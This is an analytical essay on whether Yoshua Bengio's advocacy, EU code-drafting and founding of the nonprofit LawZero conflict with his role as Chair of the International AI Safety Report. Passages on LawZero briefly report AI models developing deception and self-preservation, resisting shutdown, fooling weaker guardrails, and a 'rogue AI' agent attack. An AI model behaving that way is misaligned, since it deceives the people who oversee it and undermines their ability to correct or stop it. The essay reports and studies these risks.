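| Large training runs | Registration above a computing threshold | Registration and monitoring, with a threshold that changes over time |
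| Openly released models | The most advanced models for licence holders only | A regulator decides, not a company's chief executive |
| Defensive research | Secure laboratories in several countries, ideally nonprofit and non-governmental | Several government-funded nonprofit laboratories in liberal democracies |
| International rules | A treaty and a UN agency | Harmonised rules, perhaps with a ban on supplying countries that do not sign |

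The two programmes are very similar, and his appointment did not make his recommendations milder. The burden of proof moved from one item among many to the top of the list, and the proposals for social media accounts, labelling and biotechnology companies no longer appeared. The forum's narrower subject is enough to explain these omissions, so they are not good evidence that he had changed his mind.

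In the December statement, Bengio also conceded that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. But he wrote that all the academic work he knew of suggested that "catastrophic outcomes are a distinct possibility, not a remote one". By then he was responsible for an international assessment of much the same literature, and the interim report was still more than five months away. For anyone worried that he had committed himself in advance, this sentence matters more than the off-switch proposal, because a policy proposal need not affect how a chair reads the evidence, but he had already told legislators what he thought the evidence showed.

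A reasonable reply is that anyone qualified to chair such an assessment would have read the literature and formed a view of it. Bengio also gave senators a way to check his view. He referred them to a list on his blog of arguments against worrying about catastrophe, with his reasons for finding them unpersuasive, and wrote that he would like to be convinced. This shows that he had engaged with his opponents' arguments, but judging whether the Report treated them fairly requires reading the Report itself.

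#### How he described himself

The title page lists the same credentials as in July: professor at the Université de Montréal, founder and scientific director of Mila, and co-recipient of the Turing Award. Bengio never mentions the Report or his appointment as Chair. The Report had no findings to cite yet, but he could have mentioned the post.

Bengio's statement did not mention that another government had just commissioned him to assess the same risks. He did not use an official title to promote his own policies, which is appropriate for someone speaking in a personal capacity. It is hard to call the omission concealment, because the appointment was public, but the appointment was worth mentioning for any senator who did not know about the Bletchley summit.

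The people who helped him also overlapped somewhat. He thanked Sören Mindermann for feedback on both the July and the December papers, and Mindermann later signed the red lines call as the Report's scientific lead. The acknowledgements do not show what Mindermann contributed, so this suggests little more than that the two kinds of work drew on the same circle of people.

The UK government published the neutrality rule only eight weeks after Bengio made the statement, and the rule would not have covered it anyway.

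### Congress without Bengio, 2024 to 2026

Senators returned to the dangers of AI several times in 2026, apparently without Bengio. Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on 29 April with Max Tegmark, two Chinese experts and David Krueger, who, like Bengio, works at the Université de Montréal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* a week beforehand. The planned speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated that summer's attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

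The same attack led to a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked at the hearing for more public information about incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the right-to-warn letter, told the senators he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He published his remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

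Bengio had addressed the UN Security Council a week before that hearing, so he was not avoiding official bodies in general. He may have briefed members of Congress privately or sent them written comments, which can leave little public trace. But on the available record, the only evidence he gave Congress as Chair is his December 2023 statement, which he made before any part of the Report had been published.

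### What his appointers could have known

Bengio gave his July testimony before the post of Chair existed, so it cannot have breached the Chair's duties. It is useful as evidence of what he thought before his appointment. He repeated his warnings the following week in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), addressed to a working group of the US government's AI advisory committee. He did so again that September in a *Journal of Democracy* essay, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), where he mentioned that he had signed the pause letter.

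No known document records which of these texts British officials read before they chose him, and the dates show only that they could easily have known about them. But he had signed the year's two most prominent letters on AI risk and testified at a public Senate hearing, so the organisers of a summit on AI safety are very unlikely to have missed all of it.

Bengio's testimony badly weakens any charge that he became chair by concealing his views. He had already asked publicly for licences, bans, a treaty and a UN agency, so any government that checked would have known he had opinions on regulation. He also called for a ban on powerful systems that lacked convincing evidence of safety, which placed the burden of proof on developers, as he and others did again in the 2025 superintelligence statement.

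In July 2023 Bengio recommended to the Senate that nonprofit laboratories lead research on defences against dangerous AI, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero. Those who appointed him as chair could have known from his testimony that he favoured such organisations, but not that he would later run one. His opinions were already public when he was appointed, but that does not answer objections based on his role at LawZero.

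The testimony also does not answer a charge of open bias, because disclosing a firm opinion does not make it less firm. A critic who makes that charge accepts that everybody knew Bengio's views but argues that he still should not have had the final say. The testimony helps this critic by showing in detail what Bengio believed before the work began.

The appointers' knowledge of Bengio's views affects who can complain about them. If two companies choose an arbitrator after reading her published opinions, neither can reasonably complain about those opinions later, but a third company that had no part in the choice can. The British government is in the same position as the first two companies. The other countries that agreed to the Report at Bletchley are harder to place, because they supported the project but the UK commissioned the Chair. One of them is the United States, which had his testimony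 in its Senate records and later declined to back the 2026 edition. Readers of the Report and governments that came to power afterwards are in the third company's position, since they never agreed to the choice.

If giving the final say to a man with such definite views was a mistake, it was at least partly the British government's. Officials may have thought his scientific standing outweighed the problem, or that a varied group of writers and advisers would balance his views. Some may have wanted a chair who took catastrophic risk seriously. Without a public account of the selection, there is no way to tell which of these reasons applied.

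Officials who accepted Bengio's 2023 positions were not accepting every position he might take later. In 2023 he asked senators for regulation and for bans on unsafe systems, while in 2026 he wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable AI altogether. He had already signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, so the difference is smaller than it looks. But his confirmed term covered only 2025. If officials made a new decision to keep him on after October of that year, LawZero and the superintelligence statement were already public.

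## California's SB 1047 and the EU code of practice

In August 2024, nine months after becoming Chair, Bengio urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047, a bill on AI. At the end of September, the European Union named him as one of the experts who would draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind that can do many different tasks. Work on the Report's first full edition was under way throughout this period and ended on 5 December.

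### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, said in its *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that its action fund co-sponsored the bill.

Very few models would have fallen under the bill. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further for its own purposes) would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the thresholds for operations, but the cost thresholds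 would have changed only with inflation.

The legislators wanted to prevent "critical harm", which they defined narrowly. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last category comes close to a legal definition of loss of control. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

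Developers of these models would have had several duties:

- Before training, they had to write a safety and security protocol, including tests for critical harm, and put senior staff in charge of it. They had to publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the full one.
- They had to be able to shut down the training run, the model and any modified copies promptly. This applied only to copies under their own control, so they would not have had to switch off a model that other people had already downloaded.
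- They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- From January 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.
- They could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it applied even if the company had broken no law.

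The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, rather than making them pay for every disaster involving their models. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how well the developer had followed it. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

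The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The bill reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 18 June. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a long quotation from the right-to-warn letter, which Bengio had endorsed two weeks earlier. The Assembly passed an amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

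Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### What Bengio did for the bill

On 7 August Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers, and gave the letter to TIME as an exclusive. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for regulating AI effectively. They argued that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. They pointed out that the bill did not set up a licensing regime, make companies ask permission before training or releasing a model, or impose strict liability for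 a catastrophe. They particularly liked its protection for whistleblowers.

In 2023, Bengio had asked the US Senate for much more regulation, including licences, which SB 1047 did not require. His support for the bill was therefore a compromise, which helps explain why he called it modest while its opponents considered it drastic.

He signed as "Professor of Computer Science at Université de Montréal & Turing Award winner". Neither his signature nor the text mentions the Report. Russell, already one of the Report's senior advisers, did not mention it either. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists Russell as a contributor but not Hinton, who had joined by the January 2025 edition.

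Eight days later Bengio published his own article in Fortune. The author's note identifies him as a professor, the scientific director of Mila and a Turing laureate, and again does not mention the Report. It also discloses that Wiener's office helped arrange the article, but it is unclear from the note whether the office only placed it with the magazine or also helped write it.

Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted the article in a press release the same day. Bengio also recorded a podcast with Wiener, according to the Future of Life Institute's *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk*. Bengio made a similar case in an email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus's *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* quotes him as saying that passing the bill would show that innovation could continue under mandatory safety precautions.

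Politicians and academics often cooperate like this when a bill is before a legislature. But Bengio was now working with a contested bill's author to get it passed, which went further than signing an open letter.

By leaving the Report out of the letter and the article, Bengio kept it out of the dispute. Citing the interim edition, as he did in his 2024 essay, would have had a drawback, since an opponent could have quoted his official work against his letter. The four professors were confident that the dangers were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, while the interim report described the likelihood of the most extreme scenarios as a matter of debate among researchers. The two positions are compatible, since people often take precautions against disputed risks.

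In the Fortune article, Bengio hoped that "additional key amendments" would address some of the industry's concerns. Legislators amended the bill substantially that month, after he had endorsed it, so his endorsement does not show that he supported every detail of the version Newsom vetoed.

### The objections and his replies

Fortune (2024) reported in July that some of the bill's opponents had previously called for AI regulation. Bengio wrote his article in reply to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition and one of the bill's most prominent critics. Nine days earlier, Li (2024) had argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill would damage the American AI sector.

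Bengio responded to the charge that the bill would punish developers and stifle innovation by saying that small companies had little to fear, because few could spend $100 million on training one model. He added that the largest companies had already promised the White House and the Seoul summit that they would do much of what the bill required. A legal duty, he argued, would keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones.

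This is a good answer for a start-up that trains its own small models, but less so for one that builds on somebody else's large model and depends on the owner's willingness to release it. Bengio presented the exemption for cheaper models as protection for innovators, but Newsom later gave it as a reason for his veto because he thought it left dangerous models unregulated.

Li also wanted a "moonshot mentality", meaning a large and ambitious national effort on AI. Bengio agreed and argued that such an effort needed rigorous safety rules. Both preferred federal legislation, but Bengio did not think California could wait for it while Congress was deadlocked.

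#### Openly released models

The dispute over open models was harder to resolve. Anyone can download and modify an openly released model, and its developer cannot recall it. Under SB 1047, the developer would still have had to consider what modified copies might do and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Critics feared that companies would respond by keeping their best models private, which would hurt the universities and small firms that rely on open models.

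Bengio replied that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, an exception that legislators had written for open-source developers. As an example of harm from an open model, he said people were using one on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, against its terms of use, and nobody could withdraw it. He argued that voters' representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise the most reckless company would decide.

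Bengio had made the same argument about democracy in his essay that summer, where he compared releasing a very advanced model to publishing the genetic sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He accepted there that open models probably did more good than harm to safety at the time, because academics needed them for research. In Fortune he acknowledged that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, but he thought the burden was justified. Li's supporters could accept his facts and still reasonably disagree with that judgment.

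#### Technology or its uses

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. In this view, a model is a general tool, and its maker cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Bengio is not known to have replied to Ng about the bill, but his point about recalling models partly answers Ng's argument. If a model can help someone build a weapon and thousands of people already have copies, a law against building weapons with it comes too late to be much use. The bill also partly addressed Ng's concern by requiring reasonable care and excluding harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

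Ng's objection still has some force. Developers would have had to judge, before release, how other people might combine a model with other tools, and nobody had reliable methods for this. Bengio saw this ignorance as a reason for caution, but it also makes "reasonable care" hard for a company to define.

#### Whether the danger is real

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill and considered fears of AI catastrophe badly exaggerated. The trade association NetChoice and its allies made a similar point in the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms the bill addressed "theoretical", since nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties, and argued that the bill would create real compliance costs and legal uncertainty.

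Bengio and his co-signatories wrote that if the dangers were science fiction, as some opponents claimed, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. That is a poor argument, because a company would have to pay for audits, tests and lawyers every year whether or not any catastrophe was possible. They argued more convincingly that some of these risks could become real within years, and that it would be irresponsible to prepare for them only afterwards.

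Bengio describes LeCun as a friend he has often debated. In his essay, he complained that people who see no danger often rely on intuition and cannot describe a method for controlling advanced AI. LeCun could answer that engineers usually learn to make a machine safe as they build it. The two men disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and SB 1047 would have put much of it on developers.

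#### Self-assessment and the view from Washington

In his article, Bengio praised the bill for relying on companies to assess their own risks, but in the next paragraph he insisted that companies must not be allowed to "grade their own homework". The annual outside audit in the bill's final text partly resolves this inconsistency, although the developer would still have chosen the tests and the auditor.

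Opposition came from Democrats as well as industry. On the day Bengio's article appeared, Democrats on the US House science committee wrote to Newsom with "serious concerns" about the bill. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker that the latest amendments had improved the bill but left substantial problems in its basic design. Wiener's own party was therefore divided, and anyone who campaigned for the bill was taking sides among politicians who mostly accepted the need for some regulation.

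### California after the veto

Bengio later signed a letter with Hinton, Russell and Lessig supporting SB 813, a 2025 California bill under which state-approved independent bodies would certify that developers met safety standards. They called it the best-designed model so far because the standards could change along with the technology. Bengio listed his university and Mila as his affiliations. He had already suggested in his 2024 essay that regulators could rely on competing private nonprofits to design better safety tests.

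Wiener's own successor to SB 1047 was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it drops SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. Bengio's position on SB 53 remains unconfirmed and can't be inferred from his record or his letter supporting SB 813.

### The EU code of practice

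The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets out broad duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models. The code of practice explains in detail how to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum training cost.

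The European AI Office recruited for Bengio's role through an open call. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply by 25 August to chair four working groups. If Bengio applied through this call, as the procedure required, he did so no later than ten days after his Fortune article. The Office chose the chairs, who were unpaid, for their expertise, independence and ability to do the job.

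On 30 September the Commission named Bengio chair of Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, in an announcement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). The group had to identify technical measures to reduce systemic risks, including ways to protect a model from theft or tampering. Bengio and the other chairs read the submissions, moderated the discussions and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on each draft, and the companies that make the models had separate workshops with the chairs.

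The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Bengio and the other chairs, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, signed the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version, on the unofficial website *Code of Practice* (2025), is dated 10 July, about two months later than planned. There is no sign that Bengio stepped down before then.

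His two official jobs overlapped that winter. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists working group meetings in the week of 13 January, company workshops the following week and a plenary on 27 January. The Report's first edition came out two days later.

#### The people who worked on both

The Commission named thirteen chairs and vice-chairs. Five of them, including Bengio, are also listed as contributors to the January 2025 edition, and the Secretariat thanked a sixth for his help.

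| Person | Role in the EU code | Role in the Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical risk mitigation | Chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Lead writer |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | Thanked for support, comments or feedback |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency and copyright | Expert Advisory Panel, for Spain |
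| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Writing Group |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, internal risk management and governance | Senior adviser |

All three officers of Bengio's working group had a connection to the Report. Rajkumar had also co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, which hosts the Secretariat, and had earlier been a researcher at Mila. Juha Heikkilä, an official at the European AI Office, which appointed the chairs, was on the Report's Panel. Some of the Office's staff were therefore commenting on Bengio's drafts for the Report while others supervised his work on the code.

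The overlap seems less remarkable given how few people have both technical knowledge of these models and policy experience. Privitera, Oliver, Bommasani and Schaake had all contributed to the interim report, so the AI Office could see that they had worked on a similar document. The Office made the appointments, and there is no evidence that Bengio chose his vice-chairs.

In the Commission's biographies, Privitera and Oliver mention their work on the Report, but Bengio does not. The list of contributors that the UK government published with the first edition does not mention that the Report's Chair and its lead writer were also drafting the code, a set of European rules for the companies whose products the Report assessed.

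### Campaigning compared with drafting

Bengio supported SB 1047 without an official appointment and had no power over the outcome. He gave his opinion to elected politicians, who were free to ignore it, as Newsom did. In Europe, by contrast, he had a public appointment and a procedure to follow. The Parliament and the member states had already decided to regulate these models. The chairs had to put the law into practice convincingly while reflecting the submissions as far as they could. The AI Office and the member states' representatives then had to judge whether the result was adequate.

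Bengio's support for SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with policy neutrality, in the ordinary sense, than his work on the EU code. As chair of a drafting group for the code, he could at least claim to be carrying out a decision that others had made. But governments and experts disagreed about whether to pass laws like SB 1047 at all, and he publicly recommended the bill. This broke no rule of the Report, but an official who opposed the bill would have had an obvious reason to doubt his detachment.

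The European role raises a different and arguably more serious problem, because Bengio had the final say on the Report and also took a leading part in drafting a code on the same subject. The first edition of the Report has a long chapter on technical approaches to risk management, including training more trustworthy models and monitoring them after release. Working Group 3 had to decide which measures of this kind companies should take. If the Report found that a technique did not work well, that could embarrass a working group that wanted to require it.

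Bengio's support for SB 1047 showed a prior commitment. Helping to write the EU code gave him something closer to a professional stake, since authors usually want their work to succeed. The work was unpaid, and he shared the stake with a dozen other officers. This stake is inferred only from his roles on the code and the International AI Safety Report. No critic is known to have objected to it, and nothing suggests that he adjusted either document to suit the other.

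Bengio's role in drafting the code matters more for the Report's later publications than for the first edition. The code was still a draft when the first edition came out in January 2025, but by the time the second Key Update reviewed safeguards and risk management that November, the rules behind the code already applied to companies. The European Commission planned to enforce those rules from August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones. Any future edition that examines how well companies manage risk will have to consider practices that the code encourages, so if Bengio is still Chair, he will oversee an assessment of measures he helped to draft.

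There is a good case for letting the same people work on both the Report and the code, because a drafter who knows the evidence well is less likely to require something useless. Keeping Bengio off the code because he chaired the Report would have deprived the EU of one of its most qualified volunteers. But the Report could easily have included a sentence about his European role, which would have let readers judge the overlap for themselves.

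The EU also had stricter written rules for its chairs than the Report has for Bengio. Candidates for chair could have no financial "or other interest" that might affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the code. The final text of SB 1047 also barred members of the nine-person board that would have approved the state's regulations from owning a financial interest in a company under the board's supervision or taking on any work, paid or unpaid, that was incompatible with their duties.

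The AI Office appointed Bengio under its rules about six weeks after he had campaigned in public for a law on the same kind of AI. Its officials presumably knew this, and they evidently did not think that his strong support for regulation made him unfit to help write it. That is some support for treating opinions and interests separately, though the Office was choosing people to put a law into practice and did not need them to be neutral about whether AI should be regulated. The Report's readers do need that neutrality from its Chair, at least in his work on the text. Bengio's interests also changed when he launched LawZero in June 2025, a month before the final version of the code came out.

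## The founding and funding of LawZero

LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build powerful AI with no goals of its own. Bengio launched it on 3 June 2025, about four months after the Report's first full edition, and he directs its research. It first hopes to build a safeguard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human help. The Report assesses how dangerous agents are and how well existing safeguards work. Bengio therefore leads an organisation that raises money to solve a problem described in the Report he chairs.

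### From a project at Mila to a nonprofit

The work began well before the launch. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) dates its start to the spring of 2024, around the time the interim report came out, so Bengio was already developing the ideas behind LawZero while he oversaw the first full edition.

LawZero (2025) said in its launch announcement that Bengio had founded it in response to evidence that the most advanced models were developing dangerous behaviour, such as deception and self-preservation. In the same announcement, Bengio described the organisation as the result of a new scientific direction he took in 2023.

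Mila incubated LawZero and is now its "operating partner". LawZero's staff work on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, sits on LawZero's board. Mila also employs some of the Report's administrative staff, though nothing suggests that they work for LawZero.

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". It has no shareholders, so Bengio cannot profit from a rise in its value as the founder of a company could. It can still sell things, and Patriquin reported in July 2026 that the staff were trying to develop "sellable products" from their research.

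LawZero had just over 15 researchers at its launch and about 40 staff a year later. *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that Sam Ramadori, who used to run the building-management company BrainBox AI, became co-president alongside Bengio two weeks after the launch. Ramadori told Patriquin he could imagine a staff of 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

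### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's design, called Scientist AI, responds to a problem its team sees in how companies train today's leading models. A model first learns to imitate vast amounts of human writing, and its developers then reward it for answers that users like. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a technical paper in which Bengio and his team argue that both stages can give a model goals nobody intended, which they call "implicit agency". The model may pick up human drives from the text it imitates or learn to seek approval for its own sake. The result can be harmless flattery, but in a more capable system it could be deception or resistance to being shut down.

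Scientist AI would differ from the start of training to the moment someone uses it:

1. The developers train the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a website advertises a miracle cure, the system treats the advertisement as evidence about its author, who may be right, mistaken or dishonest.
2. The system looks for hypotheses that would explain the text and other data it has seen, and lays out its reasoning so that people can inspect it. The developers reward it only for how well its hypotheses explain the data.
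3. When someone asks it a question, it estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It does not try to please the person asking.
4. Separate computer code, which people can audit, handles any action, such as searching the web. A guardrail withholds answers that it rates as too risky.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. A non-technical overview he wrote with four LawZero colleagues states the general principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another.

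The probabilities in the third step are Bayesian posteriors, which means that they express how likely a statement is once the system has taken the known facts into account. In the standard formula, the system weights each hypothesis H by how well the evidence E supports it:

P(harm | E) = Σ P(harm | H, E) × P(H | E)

Bengio wants a predictor that considers several explanations of the evidence, because a less likely one can account for most of the risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI agent is about to run software that is either a routine update (80% likely, with a 1% chance of causing damage) or disguised malware (20% likely, with a 50% chance). The overall chance of damage is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the malware hypothesis. A system that considered only the likelier hypothesis would estimate 1% and let the agent proceed.

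The argument for safety rests mainly on "consequence invariance", the team's term for never rewarding the system for what happens in the world because of its answers. A system rewarded each time a bank fails as it predicted could learn that predicting a failure can start a panic and cause the bank to collapse. Causing a panic would not increase Scientist AI's reward, which would depend only on how well it explained existing data.

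The team's central mathematical result is that, under stated conditions, developers would be extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. To do serious harm, the system would have to coordinate its dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would push it towards that. Somebody would still have to show that a very large system, trained on real data, meets the proof's conditions. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk agree.

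*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that if someone asked the system how to cure cancer, a truthful answer might be a plan that includes building an AI agent. The system would have no goals, but a person who followed its advice could still create the danger it was meant to avoid. LawZero's answer to this is the guardrail, which would help only if it could recognise a distant danger in a plan that looked useful. The critique also expresses doubt that the method would work in practice, partly because looking for information intelligently is itself something agents do.

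Bengio has since qualified the claim that Scientist AI is the opposite of an agent. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that the idea was more compatible with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained it better. In an April 2025 talk before the launch, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he had already presented AI without goals as a possible first step towards safe agents (Bengio, 2025). LawZero could therefore end up building agents as well as supervising them.

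### Guardrails first

By the summer of 2026, LawZero had a fairly modest short-term goal. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the staff first wanted to build a tool that other companies could attach to their existing models, and mentioned Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as a possible partner. She said a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude might come "at the end".

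By 2026 LawZero was talking more about products and partners, though it still had not decided what it would eventually sell. This was more a change of emphasis than of direction. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025), published on the day of the launch, had already reported that the researchers' first task was to build a guardrail for agents.

Bengio thinks a good guardrail would be very expensive. He told The Guardian that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Otherwise the agent could presumably fool it. LawZero would then need to train its system on the same scale as the leading companies' systems. Bengio said the first aim was to demonstrate the method, so that LawZero could persuade donors, governments or AI companies to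 pay for training at that scale.

### Who pays for it

LawZero started with about US$30 million. Bloomberg gave that figure, and Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) gave "nearly $30 million". Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* put it at $40 million without naming a currency. US$30 million was worth about C$41 million at the time, so all three probably describe the same sum.

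No private donor's contribution is public.

| Funder | Known amount | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | None | June 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences, founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt | None | June 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | None | June 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | None | June 2025 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | None; at least some of it is Tallinn's money | June 2025 |
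| Gates Foundation | None; perhaps about US$5 million | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | None | By August 2026 |
| Government of Canada | C$150 million | September 2026 |
| Government of Germany | €100 million | September 2026 |

LawZero has fewer private donors than the number of names in its announcements suggests. Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving are the same organisation under two names. According to LawZero's home page, Tallinn gave through two intermediaries, Founders Pledge and a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

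The estimate of the Gates Foundation's grant comes from LawZero's running total. When LawZero (2025) announced the grant on 25 August, it said it had raised more than US$35 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* confirmed that the size of the grant was undisclosed and compared the new total with the US$30 million at the launch. The grant would be smaller than the difference between the two totals if anyone else gave money that summer.

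Of LawZero's donors, the Future of Life Institute has the closest ties to Bengio's advocacy. In 2023, after signing its pause letter, he told a journalist that he had no affiliation with the institute. By June 2025 it had given money to LawZero, and that October he signed and promoted its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. He had signed the pause letter two years before the donation became public, so there is no reason to think he signed the statement because of the money. But he could no longer say he had no connection to the institute. Critics have drawn attention to several of LawZero's funders because those funders are concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

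NVIDIA, which LawZero lists among its philanthropic backers, is an exception to that pattern. It makes the chips that most AI companies use to train their models, so a long halt to AI development would probably cost it a great deal. LawZero does not say whether NVIDIA gave money, equipment or something else.

#### Canada and Germany

Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 highlighted LawZero and Cohere as national champions, according to Mila's *Canada's national AI strategy*. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the government promised to support LawZero before anyone had named a sum, and that Saine could not yet say how much LawZero wanted.

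On 16 September, at a conference in Montreal, LawZero (2026) announced "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany, roughly six times the total it had reported a year earlier. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gave the separate amounts, which add up to slightly more than C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* treated the whole sum as secured, but LawZero's "up to" means it could be smaller. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing centre in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C.

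LawZero now gets most of its money from two governments, which gives it a strong reason to keep them happy and is hard to reconcile with its original wish to be insulated from government pressure. LawZero's announcement does not describe any conditions on the money, so it is unclear how much influence either government has gained. Public funding may also have made LawZero more independent of its private donors, who no longer provide most of its budget.

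### The board and Bengio's posts

LawZero had no full board until 15 January 2026, when LawZero (2026) named six directors:

- Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace;
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari;
- Valérie Pisano of Mila;
- John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce;
- Bengio himself.

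Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, had joined LawZero's governing bodies by September.

Bengio told Goldman that the board would help with decisions that are "not just technical", such as whom to work with and how to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". The board and council also had more practical priorities for their first year, including LawZero's fundraising and access to computing power. Bengio took on part of that responsibility nineteen days before the Report's second edition came out.

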